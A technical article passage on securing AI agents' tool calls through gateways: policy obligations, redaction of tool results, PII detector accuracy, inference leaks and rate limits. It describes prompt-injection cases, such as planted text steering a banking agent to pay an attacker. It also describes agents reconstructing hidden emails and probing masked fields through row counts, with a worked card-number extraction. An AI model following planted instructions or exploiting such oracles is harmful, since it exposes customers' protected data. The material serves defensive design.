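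The hardest case is a deny with an obligation that the enforcement point cannot meet. Suppose the shop denies any refund above 5,000 dollars and requires the gateway to alert the fraud team. The agent asks for 8,000 dollars while the alerting service is down. A base enforcement point may deny only if it can send the alert, and it cannot pay without a permit. The specification defines no other action for it. A deny-biased gateway refuses the refund, but the fraud team gets no alert. A permit-biased gateway pays the 8,000 dollars, so anyone who can disable the alerting service can get the refund.

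Deny-biased enforcement is the only sensible default for an agent's tools. Under this default, failing to meet an obligation on a denial doesn't change the outcome, since the gateway refuses the call whether or not the alert goes out. The gateway can record the failed alert and keep trying to send it. OASIS also notes that biased enforcement points may take other actions, such as consulting another decision point or reformulating and resubmitting the request.

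Permit bias suits systems in which wrongly refusing access does more harm than wrongly granting it, and Humenn's hospital might be one. A gateway with many tools may need both permit bias and deny bias. The shop could make its gateway deny-biased by default and treat an account-locking tool as an exception. It would be simpler to attach only advice to that tool, so that a failed obligation could never block it.

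### XACML 4.0: one element for obligations and advice

A committee draft of XACML 4.0, dated 9 September 2024, replaces the separate elements for obligations and advice with a single element called a *notice*. An attribute named `IsObligation` tells them apart. The earlier response would now contain this:

```xml
<Result>
  <Decision>Permit</Decision>
  <Notice Id="shop:remove-field" IsObligation="true">
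    <AttributeAssignment AttributeId="shop:field">card_number</AttributeAssignment>
  </Notice>
  <Notice Id="shop:log-in-detail"/>
</Result>
```

The new form is more compact, but OASIS makes the `IsObligation` attribute optional and sets its default to false. If the policy author forgets `IsObligation="true"`, the instruction to remove card numbers becomes advice, and a conforming gateway may skip it without reporting an error. Version 3.0 made this mistake impossible because an author had to choose one element or the other. An organization that adopted the draft could check policies as it loads them and reject any notice that omits the attribute.

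Policy authors also have to decide whether a notice applies to permits, denials or both. The `AppliesTo` attribute restricts it to one of them. Without that attribute, the notice is eligible for both, so an instruction to remove `card_number` could arrive with a denial, where there is no result to edit. A deny-biased gateway would refuse the call regardless. A base enforcement point, which may deny only if it can discharge the obligation, would first have to determine whether the obligation can be discharged when there is no field to remove.

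Other changes are more clearly helpful. A notice can have its own condition, so one rule could permit `list_customers` for all staff agents and require email addresses to be masked only for agents outside the billing team. The draft also removes some doubt about failures. If an enforcement point cannot interpret or fulfil an obligation, it must act according to its bias.

### Obligations in Cedar, Rego and AuthZEN

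Few builders of agent gateways write policies in XML. They usually use Cedar or Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent. According to Joshi and colleagues, neither language has a construct for obligations. A gateway can still deliver obligations with either one, but the method differs.

Cedar answers a request with allow or deny. Authors can put annotations on a Cedar policy, which are labelled strings that do not affect the answer:

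```cedar
@obligation("remove_field:card_number")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"call_tool",
  resource == Tool::"list_customers"
);
```

A wrapper program around Cedar turns the annotation into an obligation. It submits the request to Cedar, which returns the decision and the identifiers of the policies that determined it. The wrapper then looks up the annotations on those policies, translates each into an instruction and sends the list to the gateway. The prototype that Millstone and colleagues released works this way.

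Cedar ignores annotations when it evaluates a request, so the wrapper has to catch mistakes in them. If someone types `@obligaton`, Cedar still allows the call, and a wrapper that doesn't check annotation names finds no obligation to pass on. The wrapper should therefore reject any annotation it does not recognise when it loads the policy. It also needs a way to combine obligations when two matching policies have different annotations.

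Rego needs less machinery, because a Rego rule can return any JSON value. The decision and its obligations can be one object:

```rego
package shop.tools

default decision := {"effect": "deny", "obligations": []}

decision := {
  "effect": "permit",
  "obligations": [{"do": "remove_field", "field": "card_number"}]
} if {
  input.agent == "support"
  input.tool == "list_customers"
}
```

Joshi and colleagues describe a clumsier workaround, in which the policy author writes a separate rule to check whether an earlier logging event occurred and then chains the rules by hand. A duty that the agent performs later would need this, but the structured answer above is enough for a duty that the gateway performs on the current call. Joshi and colleagues are right that Rego gives the word `obligations` no special meaning. The engine would also return wrong names such as `"obligation"` or `"remove_feild"`,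 and it does not require the caller to refuse what it cannot handle, so the gateway's code has to enforce that rule.

The same division of labour appears in AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation for the messages between enforcement points and decision points. Its response has a Boolean `decision` and an optional `context` object for further information. A decision point could list obligations there:

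```json
{
  "decision": true,
  "context": {
    "obligations": [{ "do": "remove_field", "field": "card_number" }]
  }
}
```

A gateway written for such obligations can follow them, but one that reads only `decision` treats `true` as a plain allow. If the shop later switched to another AuthZEN-compatible gateway, card numbers could start passing through unredacted without any change to the policy. A decision point can prevent this by requiring the gateway to list the obligations it supports in its request, and denying the call if a required one is missing. Engovatov agreed in 2002 that adding a protocol of this kind to XACML would be unworkably complex. For a single organisation with a dozen obligations and a few gateways, a version number in the request may be enough.

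### Duties for the gateway and duties for the agent

The gateway carries out every obligation described so far. AgenticRei, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, assigns obligations to the agent, such as notifying the chief information security officer after a software installation.

Joshi and colleagues place this in *deontic logic*, the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required. Their policies can contain permissions, prohibitions, obligations and *dispensations*, which release an agent from an obligation. In their fullest example, a policy forbids a bank's payments agent to make high-value payments on its own. If a treasury officer has approved the payment, a higher-priority permission overrides the prohibition. The approved payment then creates an obligation to file a currency transaction report within 15 days with FinCEN, the US agency that collects such reports. If the other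 party belongs to a legally exempt class, a dispensation cancels the obligation.

The dispensation is a useful addition to XACML, where an enforcement point that cannot discharge an obligation can only follow its bias. With a dispensation, the organisation can decide in advance when a duty lapses and record that decision in the policy. Humenn's hospital could have exempted emergency surgery from the email requirement, and a failed mail server would then not have affected the surgeon.

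A duty with a 15-day deadline cannot be a condition for releasing the result of a call, because the agent needs to know today whether the payment went through. In the system Joshi and colleagues describe, issuing an obligation is deterministic, because the system registers it before the agent receives the result, whatever the model does. They acknowledge that discharging it depends on the agent's behaviour, which the system monitors through deadlines and later audits. They note that organisations and legal systems handle obligations in the same way.

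The comparison with law is imperfect because a company that fails to file a report can expect to be fined, while an agent that forgets to send a notice faces no penalty. The text that misled the agent into installing the software may also have told it not to report the installation. AgenticRei would still block a forbidden action prompted by a planted instruction. But if the agent neglects a duty that follows a permitted action, AgenticRei can only escalate once the deadline has passed.

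Proving that an obligation was met is another open problem. The system needs to know that the notice arrived, and the agent's own report is poor evidence. Joshi and colleagues propose that the security officer's system issue a digitally signed receipt, which AgenticRei would store beside the obligation. One query could then list every obligation issued in a month with its deadline and receipt. This work is still in progress, and the current prototype only simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer's name with a list of trusted names. It does not verify cryptographic signatures.

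A shop that wants firmer guarantees can often move the duty from the agent to the gateway. There are a few ways to do this, depending on what the duty requires:

- The gateway performs the task itself. It already has all the facts that a notice to the security officer needs, for example.
- The gateway makes the duty a condition of the agent's next step. It can refuse a second installation until it has seen the agent's call to the notification tool. The agent might still stop after the first installation and never send the notice.
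- The gateway only watches, as AgenticRei does, and tells a person when the deadline passes. This is the best available option when the task needs judgement, such as writing an explanation of why the software was necessary.

XACML specifies in some detail when an enforcement point must refuse access over an obligation, but it has no deadlines, escalations or dispensations. Joshi and colleagues describe it accurately in their discussion of related work, where they acknowledge that XACML has obligations but object that these are annotations directed at the enforcement point, without any management of their life cycle. Their abstract, however, states that XACML, Rego and Cedar address only permissions and prohibitions, which is inaccurate for XACML. The missing life cycle hardly matters for redaction, which begins and ends within one call, but it matters a great deal for the currency report.

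### An obligation attached to a denial

An obligation can also accompany a refusal and tell the agent what to do next. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, build this into an access-control system for agents. Each rule in their policy is a triple,

*r* = (*φ*, *e*, *o*),

in which *φ* is a test, *e* is allow or deny, and *o* is feedback that they call an obligation. The engine tries the rules in order and applies the first one whose test succeeds. If none does, a final rule denies the call.

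A language model first describes the proposed call by choosing values from fixed lists for five attributes: whether the user wants an action at all, how clear the request is, how risky the action is, whether the tool serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments fit the request. Fixed rules, not the model, then decide by testing these values rather than the tool's name or the amount of money.

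In one of the paper's worked examples, a user asks a banking agent to return the excess from a dinner payment to a friend. An attacker has planted text that tells the agent to use the same `send_money` tool to pay one cent to the attacker's account, with a subject line that discloses the friend's account number. The tool fits the user's goal but the arguments do not, so the fourth rule denies the call. The gate then returns feedback as a tool result, telling the agent that the input does not match the user's request and to continue only with calls that the original task needs. When it can, the gate also names the unsupported item, such as the attacker's account. The agent can then make the payment to the friend, which the rules allow.

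This obligation has two parts. The gate has to deliver the message, which it can do reliably, and the agent is supposed to follow it, though nothing forces it to. Ignoring the message is much less dangerous than forgetting a notice in AgenticRei, because the payment has not happened. If the agent proposes the same call again, the same ordered rules apply.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the message helps. They picked 70 attack cases in which the policy had denied something and ran them three times on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, with different kinds of feedback:

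| Feedback after a denial | User's task completed | Attack succeeded | Task completed after a denial | Agent denied repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 60.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| "Tool call denied" only | 52.9% | 0% | 32.5% | 70.0% |
| No message | 50.0% | 2.9% | 34.9% | 76.7% |

The first two columns cover all 70 cases, and the last two cover only the runs with a denial. Agents that received an explanation finished more tasks and had fewer repeated denials. The differences are small in absolute terms. Agents given a full explanation completed five more tasks than those given a bare refusal, and two attacks succeeded when agents received no message. The test used one model and a sample chosen for its denials, so it suggests that explanations help but doesn't show how much they would help elsewhere.

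It does bear on how much a gateway's error messages should reveal, which every designer has to decide. The opaque failures that Millstone and colleagues return resemble the middle row of the table. If the pattern holds more widely, that secrecy prevents some tasks from being completed. A designer could reduce this loss with messages that describe what is wrong with the call, such as an amount above the limit, without revealing the rule that caught it.

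On the full benchmark of 7,545 attack cases, with another model, Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the success rate of attacks from 26.5 to 0 per cent, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 62.4 to 50.1 per cent. These figures measure the combined effect of the attributes, rules and feedback, so they are weak evidence about the obligations alone.

Using a language model inside the decision point can also make obligations vary between identical calls. Ma and colleagues repeated 50 authorisation queries 20 times each with identical inputs. The five attributes came out the same in every run for only 6 per cent of the queries, and the final verdict did so for 42 per cent. Of the nine rules that come before any default or approval, six can apply to a refused call, depending on the circumstances. Each has its own message, so even a call that is refused every time could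 come back with different instructions. An agent can cope with a differently worded refusal, but redaction needs to be more consistent. If a shop based redaction on model-inferred attributes, the same call could return card numbers on some runs and not on others. Its obligations to remove data should depend on facts that the gateway can establish without a model, such as the agent's identity, the tool's name and the fields in the result.

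## Redaction of tool results and arguments

Redaction removes or hides part of a tool's result, or of a call's arguments, before it travels on. Millstone and colleagues divide the work into steps that run in a fixed order, each on the output of the one before. In outline, the agent receives

clean(mask(strip(filter(tool(narrow(*call*))))))

The gateway narrows the call before passing it to the tool. After the tool runs, the gateway filters out whole records, strips fields, masks some of what remains and cleans the envelope, which is everything in the response that surrounds the records.

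### One call, step by step

Suppose the support agent calls `list_customers` to get 500 customers in Leeds. The shop has added a `fraud_review` field to its records, and the agent must not see customers under investigation or learn that there are any.

The gateway starts by *narrowing the query*. The policy allows 50 records, so the gateway lowers the limit:

```json
{ "city": "Leeds", "limit": 50 }
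```

A policy can also add a condition, such as `country = UK`, to the agent's query. The gateway must first put brackets around the agent's condition, because databases normally apply AND before OR. If the agent asked for `city = York OR city = Leeds`, appending `AND country = UK` without brackets would match every York in the world. Millstone and colleagues require the gateway to refuse the call if it cannot guarantee that the two conditions are joined correctly. In their tests, the mock database mishandled joined queries in 116 trials, and in 65 of those the resulting filter was too broad.

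The tool finds three customers:

```json
{
  "customers": [
    { "name": "Ana Ruiz", "email": "ana.ruiz@example.com",
      "card_number": "4111 1111 1111 1111", "fraud_review": false,
      "notes": "Parcel arrived damaged. Wants a refund." },
    { "name": "Tom Birch", "email": "tom.birch@example.com",
      "card_number": "4012 8888 8888 1881", "fraud_review": false,
      "notes": "Rang to say use 5555 5555 5555 4444 from now on." },
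    { "name": "Iris Cole", "email": "iris.cole@example.com",
      "card_number": "6011 1111 1111 1117", "fraud_review": true,
      "notes": "Three chargebacks in May." }
  ],
  "total": 3,
  "next_cursor": "iris.cole@example.com"
}
```

The gateway now *filters records* and drops Iris Cole's record. If the tool had ignored the limit, the gateway would also cut the list to 50 here.

```json
{
  "customers": [
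    { "name": "Ana Ruiz", "email": "ana.ruiz@example.com",
      "card_number": "4111 1111 1111 1111", "fraud_review": false,
      "notes": "Parcel arrived damaged. Wants a refund." },
    { "name": "Tom Birch", "email": "tom.birch@example.com",
      "card_number": "4012 8888 8888 1881", "fraud_review": false,
      "notes": "Rang to say use 5555 5555 5555 4444 from now on." }
  ],
  "total": 3,
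  "next_cursor": "iris.cole@example.com"
}
```

Next it *strips fields*, removing `card_number` and `fraud_review`:

```json
{
  "customers": [
    { "name": "Ana Ruiz", "email": "ana.ruiz@example.com",
      "notes": "Parcel arrived damaged. Wants a refund." },
    { "name": "Tom Birch", "email": "tom.birch@example.com",
      "notes": "Rang to say use 5555 5555 5555 4444 from now on." }
  ],
  "total": 3,
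  "next_cursor": "iris.cole@example.com"
}
```

It then *masks values* in the fields that stay, which here means the email addresses:

```json
{
  "customers": [
    { "name": "Ana Ruiz", "email": "a***@example.com",
      "notes": "Parcel arrived damaged. Wants a refund." },
    { "name": "Tom Birch", "email": "t***@example.com",
      "notes": "Rang to say use 5555 5555 5555 4444 from now on." }
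  ],
  "total": 3,
  "next_cursor": "iris.cole@example.com"
}
```

After that it *masks patterns* in free text. A rule for card numbers finds the one in Tom Birch's notes:

```json
{
  "customers": [
    { "name": "Ana Ruiz", "email": "a***@example.com",
      "notes": "Parcel arrived damaged. Wants a refund." },
    { "name": "Tom Birch", "email": "t***@example.com",
      "notes": "Rang to say use [CARD] from now on." }
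  ],
  "total": 3,
  "next_cursor": "iris.cole@example.com"
}
```

The envelope still gives Iris Cole away. The total is one more than the number of records, and the cursor, a bookmark for fetching the next page, contains her email address. The gateway *cleans the envelope* by correcting the total and swapping the cursor for a code that only the gateway can translate back:

```json
{
  "customers": [
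    { "name": "Ana Ruiz", "email": "a***@example.com",
      "notes": "Parcel arrived damaged. Wants a refund." },
    { "name": "Tom Birch", "email": "t***@example.com",
      "notes": "Rang to say use [CARD] from now on." }
  ],
  "total": 2,
  "next_cursor": "c_81f0"
}
```

The gateway also rebuilds the text copy of the records from this edited version. Error messages also need redaction, since a database error such as "duplicate value 4111 1111 1111 1111" can contain the same data that the gateway strips from successful results.

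The gateway has to filter records before it strips fields, because the filter tests `fraud_review`, a field the agent is not allowed to see. If the gateway stripped first, that field would be missing from every record. A filter that treated a missing field as "false" would let Iris Cole's record through, and one that treated it as an error would remove every record.

The gateway could instead put the fraud condition into the query, so her record would never leave the database. This also avoids short pages. If a tool fetches 50 records and the gateway removes one, the agent can tell that something is missing because it gets a page of 49 with more to follow. But filtering the result works with any tool, even one with no suitable argument.

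Masking rules need to run in a fixed order, and the text one rule inserts must not match a later rule. If one rule replaced email addresses with 16-digit codes, a later rule for card numbers might match those codes and replace them again.

### Structural redaction and pattern masking

Filtering records and stripping fields are *structural redaction*. The gateway finds the data by its place in the result, regardless of what the data looks like. If the gateway strips `card_number`, Ana Ruiz's card number is absent from that response, provided that the schema describes the result correctly and no remaining field repeats the number. The gateway can check for repeats by searching the rest of the result for the same digits. Replacing a field's whole value with a fixed marker gives the same guarantee, but a partial mask such as `a***@example.com` does not, because part of the value stays in the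 response.

*Pattern masking* recognises sensitive data by its appearance or the words around it, and it can't guarantee that it will mask all sensitive data or only sensitive data. A rule that looks for 16 digits and applies the Luhn check, a checksum that card numbers satisfy, will catch Tom Birch's second card number. It will also mask about one in ten 16-digit order numbers, which pass the check by chance. A rule that also requires a nearby word like "card" or "payment" would leave the order numbers unmasked but miss Tom Birch's number, because his note contains neither word.

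Structural rules can also go out of date. A rule that removes `card_number` won't remove a `backup_card` field that the supplier adds next month. Millstone and colleagues instead list the fields to keep, which is default deny applied to data. For the shop, the list would be `name`, `email` and `notes`, and any new field would stay hidden until someone added it to the list.

### Tools that do not describe their output

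Structural redaction depends on knowing what a result will contain. An MCP tool can declare this in an *output schema*, but the protocol has supported these only since mid-2025, and most tools don't use them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools on 100 open-source servers. All the tools declared an input schema, but only 234 (12.6 per cent) declared an output schema.

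Shi and colleagues took their servers from a GitHub search ranked by stars and screened them by hand, so the sample consists of popular projects and the figure for all MCP servers could differ. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) shows how much selection can matter. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from part of the official registry and got 195 of them to start. Of their tools, 58.8 per cent lacked the optional safety annotations, against 41.5 per cent in a hand-picked sample. The bias in Shi and colleagues' figure could run either way. Afsar's comparison might suggest that output schemas are even rarer among all servers than among popular ones, but only 17.5 per cent of the tools in Shi and colleagues' sample had annotations, a smaller share than in Afsar's random draw.

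If `list_customers` had no schema and returned a paragraph of text, the gateway would have no `card_number` field to strip and could only search for patterns. Millstone and colleagues see two remedies. The server's developer can add a schema, or the organisation can write one for the gateway and keep it matched to what the server returns. The second is often the only choice with a supplier's server, but the supplier may change the output without notice. The gateway can limit the damage from such a change by checking every result against the schema and withholding any that doesn't fit.

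### How well detectors find personal data

A detector's *recall* is the share of real secrets that it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its findings that are real. A detector with low recall lets secrets through, while one with low precision masks order numbers and dates that the agent needs. *F1* combines the two measures into one score, their harmonic mean.

Published results vary greatly, even for a single detector. Four 2026 papers report results for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that anyone can download and run: *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin), *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues), *GLiNER2-PII*, and *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*. The last paper used the small synthetic test set that comes with the model.

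| Test material | Evaluation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses in two datasets | Hsu and Berlin | Not reported | 0.99 |
| Phone numbers in the same datasets | Hsu and Berlin | Not reported | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| Legal and medical text | *GLiNER2-PII* | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| 100 synthetic samples | *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting* | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Highly sensitive data in 25 languages | Vats and colleagues | Not reported | 0.57 |

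Part of the spread comes from what each test counts as a success. Hsu and Berlin check only whether the detector flags a text as containing an item such as an email address. *GLiNER2-PII* requires the exact start and end of each item, while Vats and colleagues accept any overlap. A gateway has to locate a card number to replace it, so Hsu and Berlin's score overstates how well a detector would work for masking. Their score would suit a gateway that withheld the whole note whenever the detector found something in it.

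A detector's test score depends as much on the labels as on the detector. Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, trained a small detector and tested it under two sets of labels for the same text. On a dataset in eight languages, its recall on social security numbers was 0.92 with their labels and 0.24 with the dataset's original ones, which often count a string of digits as a social security number when nothing in the sentence identifies it. By contrast, their rules for card numbers require the text to identify the number as a card. On a strict reading, Tom Birch's note doesn't do this, so a detector could score perfectly under those rules and still pass his number to the agent.

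The Cisco detector was also weaker in some languages. It found nearly all the English card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels recognised, but only about 65 per cent of those in Hindi and Telugu. Hsu and Berlin also found that when competing detectors missed an item, they had usually put it in the wrong category, for example by labelling a German customer's card number as a phone number. A policy that masks card numbers but lets phone numbers through would leak that card number.

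Rules work well on rigid formats. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that rule-based matching achieved F1 scores of 100 per cent for emails and tokens and 95.5 per cent for bank cards on its own benchmark. Rules do much worse on broader material. *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several datasets and requires exact matches, reports a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.13 for Presidio, an open-source toolkit that combines such rules with a language-processing model. In the test by Vats and colleagues, Presidio found 7 per cent of the most sensitive items, which include health, religion and dates of birth. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio had high recall on maths tutoring sessions but repeatedly mistook ordinary numbers in the exercises for personal data.

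Large language models did best in the test by Vats and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77 per cent of the most sensitive items and 84 per cent of partial ones, such as the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 2 per cent of the partial items. The test text was synthetic, and Claude still missed almost a quarter of the most sensitive items. Using such a model would add a slow and costly step to every result, and text planted in a record might mislead the detector as well as the agent.

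Even an excellent detector leaks when a result contains many secrets. If it finds each one with probability *r*, independently of the others, then for a page with *n* secrets

expected leaks = *n*(1 − *r*), and chance of no leak = *rⁿ*.

For 50 secrets:

| Recall | Average number leaked | Chance that none leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

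In practice, a detector's errors are not independent. If all 50 secrets have the same unusual format, the detector may miss every one or none. At 95 per cent recall the average is still 2.5 leaks, but that could mean many pages with no leaks and an occasional page that leaks all 50 secrets. Hsu and Berlin advise against relying on a detector alone. The shop would do better to move card numbers out of the notes and into a field, where the gateway can strip them.

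### Reversible tokens

The mask `a***@example.com` hides Ana Ruiz's address, but it also prevents the agent from writing to her. With a *reversible token*, the gateway instead replaces the address with a placeholder such as `email_7f3a` and stores the pair. When the agent calls `send_email` with `email_7f3a` as the recipient, the gateway restores the real address before forwarding the call, so the email reaches her without exposing her address to the model.

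The gateway must replace a token with the original value only in the argument where that value belongs. If it did so everywhere, a planted instruction could get the agent to write `email_7f3a` in the body of a message to an attacker, and the gateway would fill in the address. Each token should also expire and work only for the agent that received it.

Other replacements also have drawbacks. According to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting*, Presidio can substitute a hash, a redaction marker or a numbered label, but not a consistent fake value of the same type. A plain hash hides a card number poorly. If an attacker knows the first six digits, which identify the issuer, the checksum leaves only a billion possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in minutes. Realistic fakes keep the text readable, but the agent can't tell them from real data, so it might send Ana Ruiz's refund confirmation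 to an invented address that belongs to somebody else.

### Arguments on the way out

Redaction can also apply to what the agent sends. Suppose the card rule missed Tom Birch's number and the agent now includes it in an email:

```json
{
  "to": "accounts@supplier.example",
  "body": "Please charge 5555 5555 5555 4444 for the replacement."
}
```

The gateway can mask the number in `body` or refuse the call. If it masked the number, the supplier would receive a sentence that makes no sense, and the agent would proceed as if it had sent a usable number. Since the call hasn't run yet, it is usually better to refuse it and explain the problem.

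Masking arguments is riskier still when a tool writes to a database. For example, an `update_customer` tool might take a complete record. An agent reads Ana Ruiz's record, corrects her name and sends everything back, including the masked address `a***@example.com`, which overwrites her real one. Millstone and colleagues deal with this by naming fields that the agent may not write. The gateway removes those fields from the update if the tool leaves missing fields unchanged, and otherwise must refuse the call.

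Some products already inspect both tool arguments and results. MuleSoft's *Omni Gateway Agent Policies* lists a personal-data detector for MCP requests and responses. Open-source gateways vary more. Agent Security Index's *The best open-source MCP gateways in 2026* (2026) notes that agentgateway began inspecting tool outputs by default only with version 1.7.0, released on 27 October 2026.

Outgoing text is harder to check than incoming text because the agent chooses its form. An attacker can instruct the agent to encode the card number or spell it out in words, and a pattern that matches digits will miss it. A structural limit on `send_email` would be stronger, such as allowing only recipients who are customers of the shop or only messages built from approved templates.

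### Results that arrive in pieces

When a server streams a response in parts, a card number can be split between two of them. If one part ends with `5555 5555 55` and the next begins with `55 4444`, a gateway that checks each part separately finds no card number in either. The gateway has to hold back enough text to recognise a pattern that crosses the boundary. For a 19-character card number, it holds back the last 18 characters until more text arrives. A detector that relies on context may need the whole sentence, and a filter needs the whole record.

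The gateway also cannot correct a total that it has already forwarded, or recall the first half of a result if redaction fails in the second. Waiting for the complete result avoids these problems, but uses more memory and adds some delay. This is acceptable for most tools, because the agent needs the whole result before its next step anyway. The exception is a tool that runs for a long time and reports progress. Its progress messages also need redaction if they can contain customer data.

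### Rebuilding a value that never arrived

Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, distinguish *access controls*, which regulate what data a user may read, from *inference controls*, which prevent a user from deducing confidential data from permitted answers. Redaction is an access control. Two failures in the tests by Millstone and colleagues involved inference, although the gateway had fully enforced its policy.

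In four of 1,065 trials with the full set of controls, the agent's final answer contained an exact email address that had never entered its context. The agent had inferred the address from a visible name and the organisation's format for email addresses. In some of these answers, it wrote out the address while explaining why it would not disclose it.

The shop's mask makes the hidden address easy to guess. Anyone who saw "Ana Ruiz" and `a***@example.com` would try `ana.ruiz@example.com`. Removing the whole field would help with customers, who use many email providers, but much less with staff, because a single visible address reveals the pattern for everyone. An agent could also test its guess by sending a message and seeing whether it bounced. Hiding a value that can be inferred from visible data protects very little, so the shop would have to hide the name as well or accept that the address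 is not secret.

### Row counts as an oracle

In the second failure, the agent learned parts of a masked email address without guesswork. It could not read the email field, but it could filter on it, because the database applied the filter to the real addresses before the gateway masked them. The agent tried increasingly specific filters and reported how many rows matched, which was two for `@partner` and one each for `yara` and `singh`. The row count was an *oracle*, a source of information about a value the agent could not see. The automatic check for exact protected values recorded no failure.

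The same method could recover a whole card number if `list_customers` let the agent filter on any field. The agent would ask for customers named Ana Ruiz whose `card_number` starts with 1, then 2, and so on until her record appears, then repeat this for the next digit. Each digit takes at most nine calls, since nine wrong guesses leave only one possibility, so 16 digits take at most 144. At the shop's limit of 12 calls a minute with a burst of 10, 144 calls take about 11 minutes. They would use no more than 16 of the day's 200 records, because a wrong guess returns nothing.

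Millstone and colleagues recognise this as a modern case of a problem that *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) described for statistical databases. These databases answer questions about groups, such as how many people match a description or what they earn in total, but are supposed to reveal nothing about individuals. An obvious precaution is for the database to refuse questions about groups that are too small. It must also refuse questions about nearly everyone, because subtracting the answer from the total gives the answer for the few people left out.

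Their example has 12 university employees, and the database answers only questions that match between 2 and 10 of them. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so the database refuses to give the total salary of "female computer science professors". The questioner splits the description *C* into two parts, *A* = "female" and *B* = "computer science professor", and forms the *tracker* *T* = "female and not a computer science professor". For a count or a sum *q*,

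*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

There are five women, four of whom are not computer science professors, so *C* describes exactly one person. The five women earn 90,000 dollars in total and those four earn 75,000, so Dodd earns 15,000. Both groups were large enough for the database to answer queries about them.

That tracker works only for Dodd. A *general tracker* works for everybody. If the smallest permitted group is *k* out of *n* people, any group *T* with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will do. For a description *C* that matches too few people,

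*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − [*q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*)].

The first two terms count everyone once and the members of *C* once more. With *T* = "male", the counts are 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, and the salaries in thousands are 119 + 90 − 194 = 15. Denning and colleagues showed that almost all databases have a general tracker and that it is usually easy to find. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

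### Defences against counting

Millstone and colleagues name three possible defences: coarser counts and cursors, minimum group sizes, and query budgets that account for earlier queries. They tested none of them, and research on statistical databases gives reason for caution about all three.

Trackers defeat a minimum group size by combining allowed queries to work out a withheld count. Suppose a tool returns only counts of five or more, and a shop has 40 customers in Leeds. The agent asks for the number of customers in Leeds, and then for the number excluding anyone named Ana Ruiz whose card starts with 4. If the answers are 40 and 39, the agent learns that her card starts with 4.

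Coarser or noisy counts make each answer less useful to an attacker, but the attacker can ask many questions. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) describes how averaging answers can remove the noise added by the method behind the Australian Bureau of Statistics' census tool, TableBuilder. The demonstration used synthetic data, and the bureau acknowledged that the attack related to its tool.

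A budget limits the number of queries, but according to the same work on averaging attacks, nobody knows exactly how many are safe. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) adds that tracking previous queries is a computational burden, and that several users can pool their answers to get around the limit. An organisation with many agents would have to count their queries together.

*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) describes a more exact form of history tracking. A decision point models what each user could believe about the data, and the policy limits how confident a user may become about each secret. This requires assumptions about what the user knew at the start, which are hard to make for a language model that has already learned, for example, how companies form their email addresses.

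Coarsening the total and requiring at least five records do not suit a tool like `list_customers` very well. The agent can count the records it receives, and the minimum would prevent it from looking up a single customer, which is its job. The better defence is to refuse any call that filters, sorts or searches on a hidden field. Millstone and colleagues warn against forbidding such filters altogether, because the gateway's own rules use them. The shop's gateway must still be able to exclude customers under fraud review, so the ban should cover only conditions that the agent supplies. A general search box is a common gap, since a search for "4111" may look through every field, including the hidden ones.

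### When the agent takes a partial view for the whole

Redaction can also cause an agent to give wrong answers. After the gateway removes Iris Cole from the customer list, the agent has no way of knowing that the list is incomplete. It may report that the shop has two customers in Leeds, or tell Iris that she has no account if she writes in about a late parcel.

Warning the support agent that data has been withheld can reveal that protected data exists, as Millstone and colleagues point out. If a search for Iris Cole returned "1 record withheld", the agent would learn that she is a customer and that the shop is hiding her record. The agent could tell her this, and she might guess that she is under investigation.

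A permanent warning in the description of `list_customers` avoids this. It could state that results may omit some customers and that the agent should pass a case to staff when it cannot find someone. The warning is the same whether or not the gateway has withheld anything, so it reveals nothing about a particular customer. However, staff will also receive cases from people who have no account.

The gateway can tell the agent about most other redactions. Every customer has a card number, so disclosing that the gateway removes card numbers reveals nothing sensitive. The production gateway that Millstone and colleagues describe does this in the list of tools, where each agent sees an output schema without the fields that its policy strips. The agent then does not expect a card number or waste calls looking for one. The tool's description can also state the 50-record limit, which is not secret,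 so that the agent knows to ask for the next page.

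## Rate limits and budgets

An agent can get around the 50-record limit on `list_customers` by requesting one page after another until it has read the whole table, and each call complies with the policy. To prevent this, the gateway has to keep a count across calls. A *rate limit* caps the number of calls in a period of time, and a *budget* caps a cumulative quantity, such as records read or money spent.

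### Why agents need limits

A staff member opening one customer record every ten seconds would need almost 17 hours to get through 6,000. The slowness of manual work used to limit access, but an agent can request records as fast as the tool returns them, so the shop has to set a limit itself.

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) announces new limits in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon Web Services' platform for running agents. In one example of the problems they address, an agent calls a failing tool repeatedly overnight and uses up its allowance of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. In another, an agent places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing tracks the total. AWS says that teams run into unintended consumption, but it names no incident, so the examples don't show how often such problems occur.

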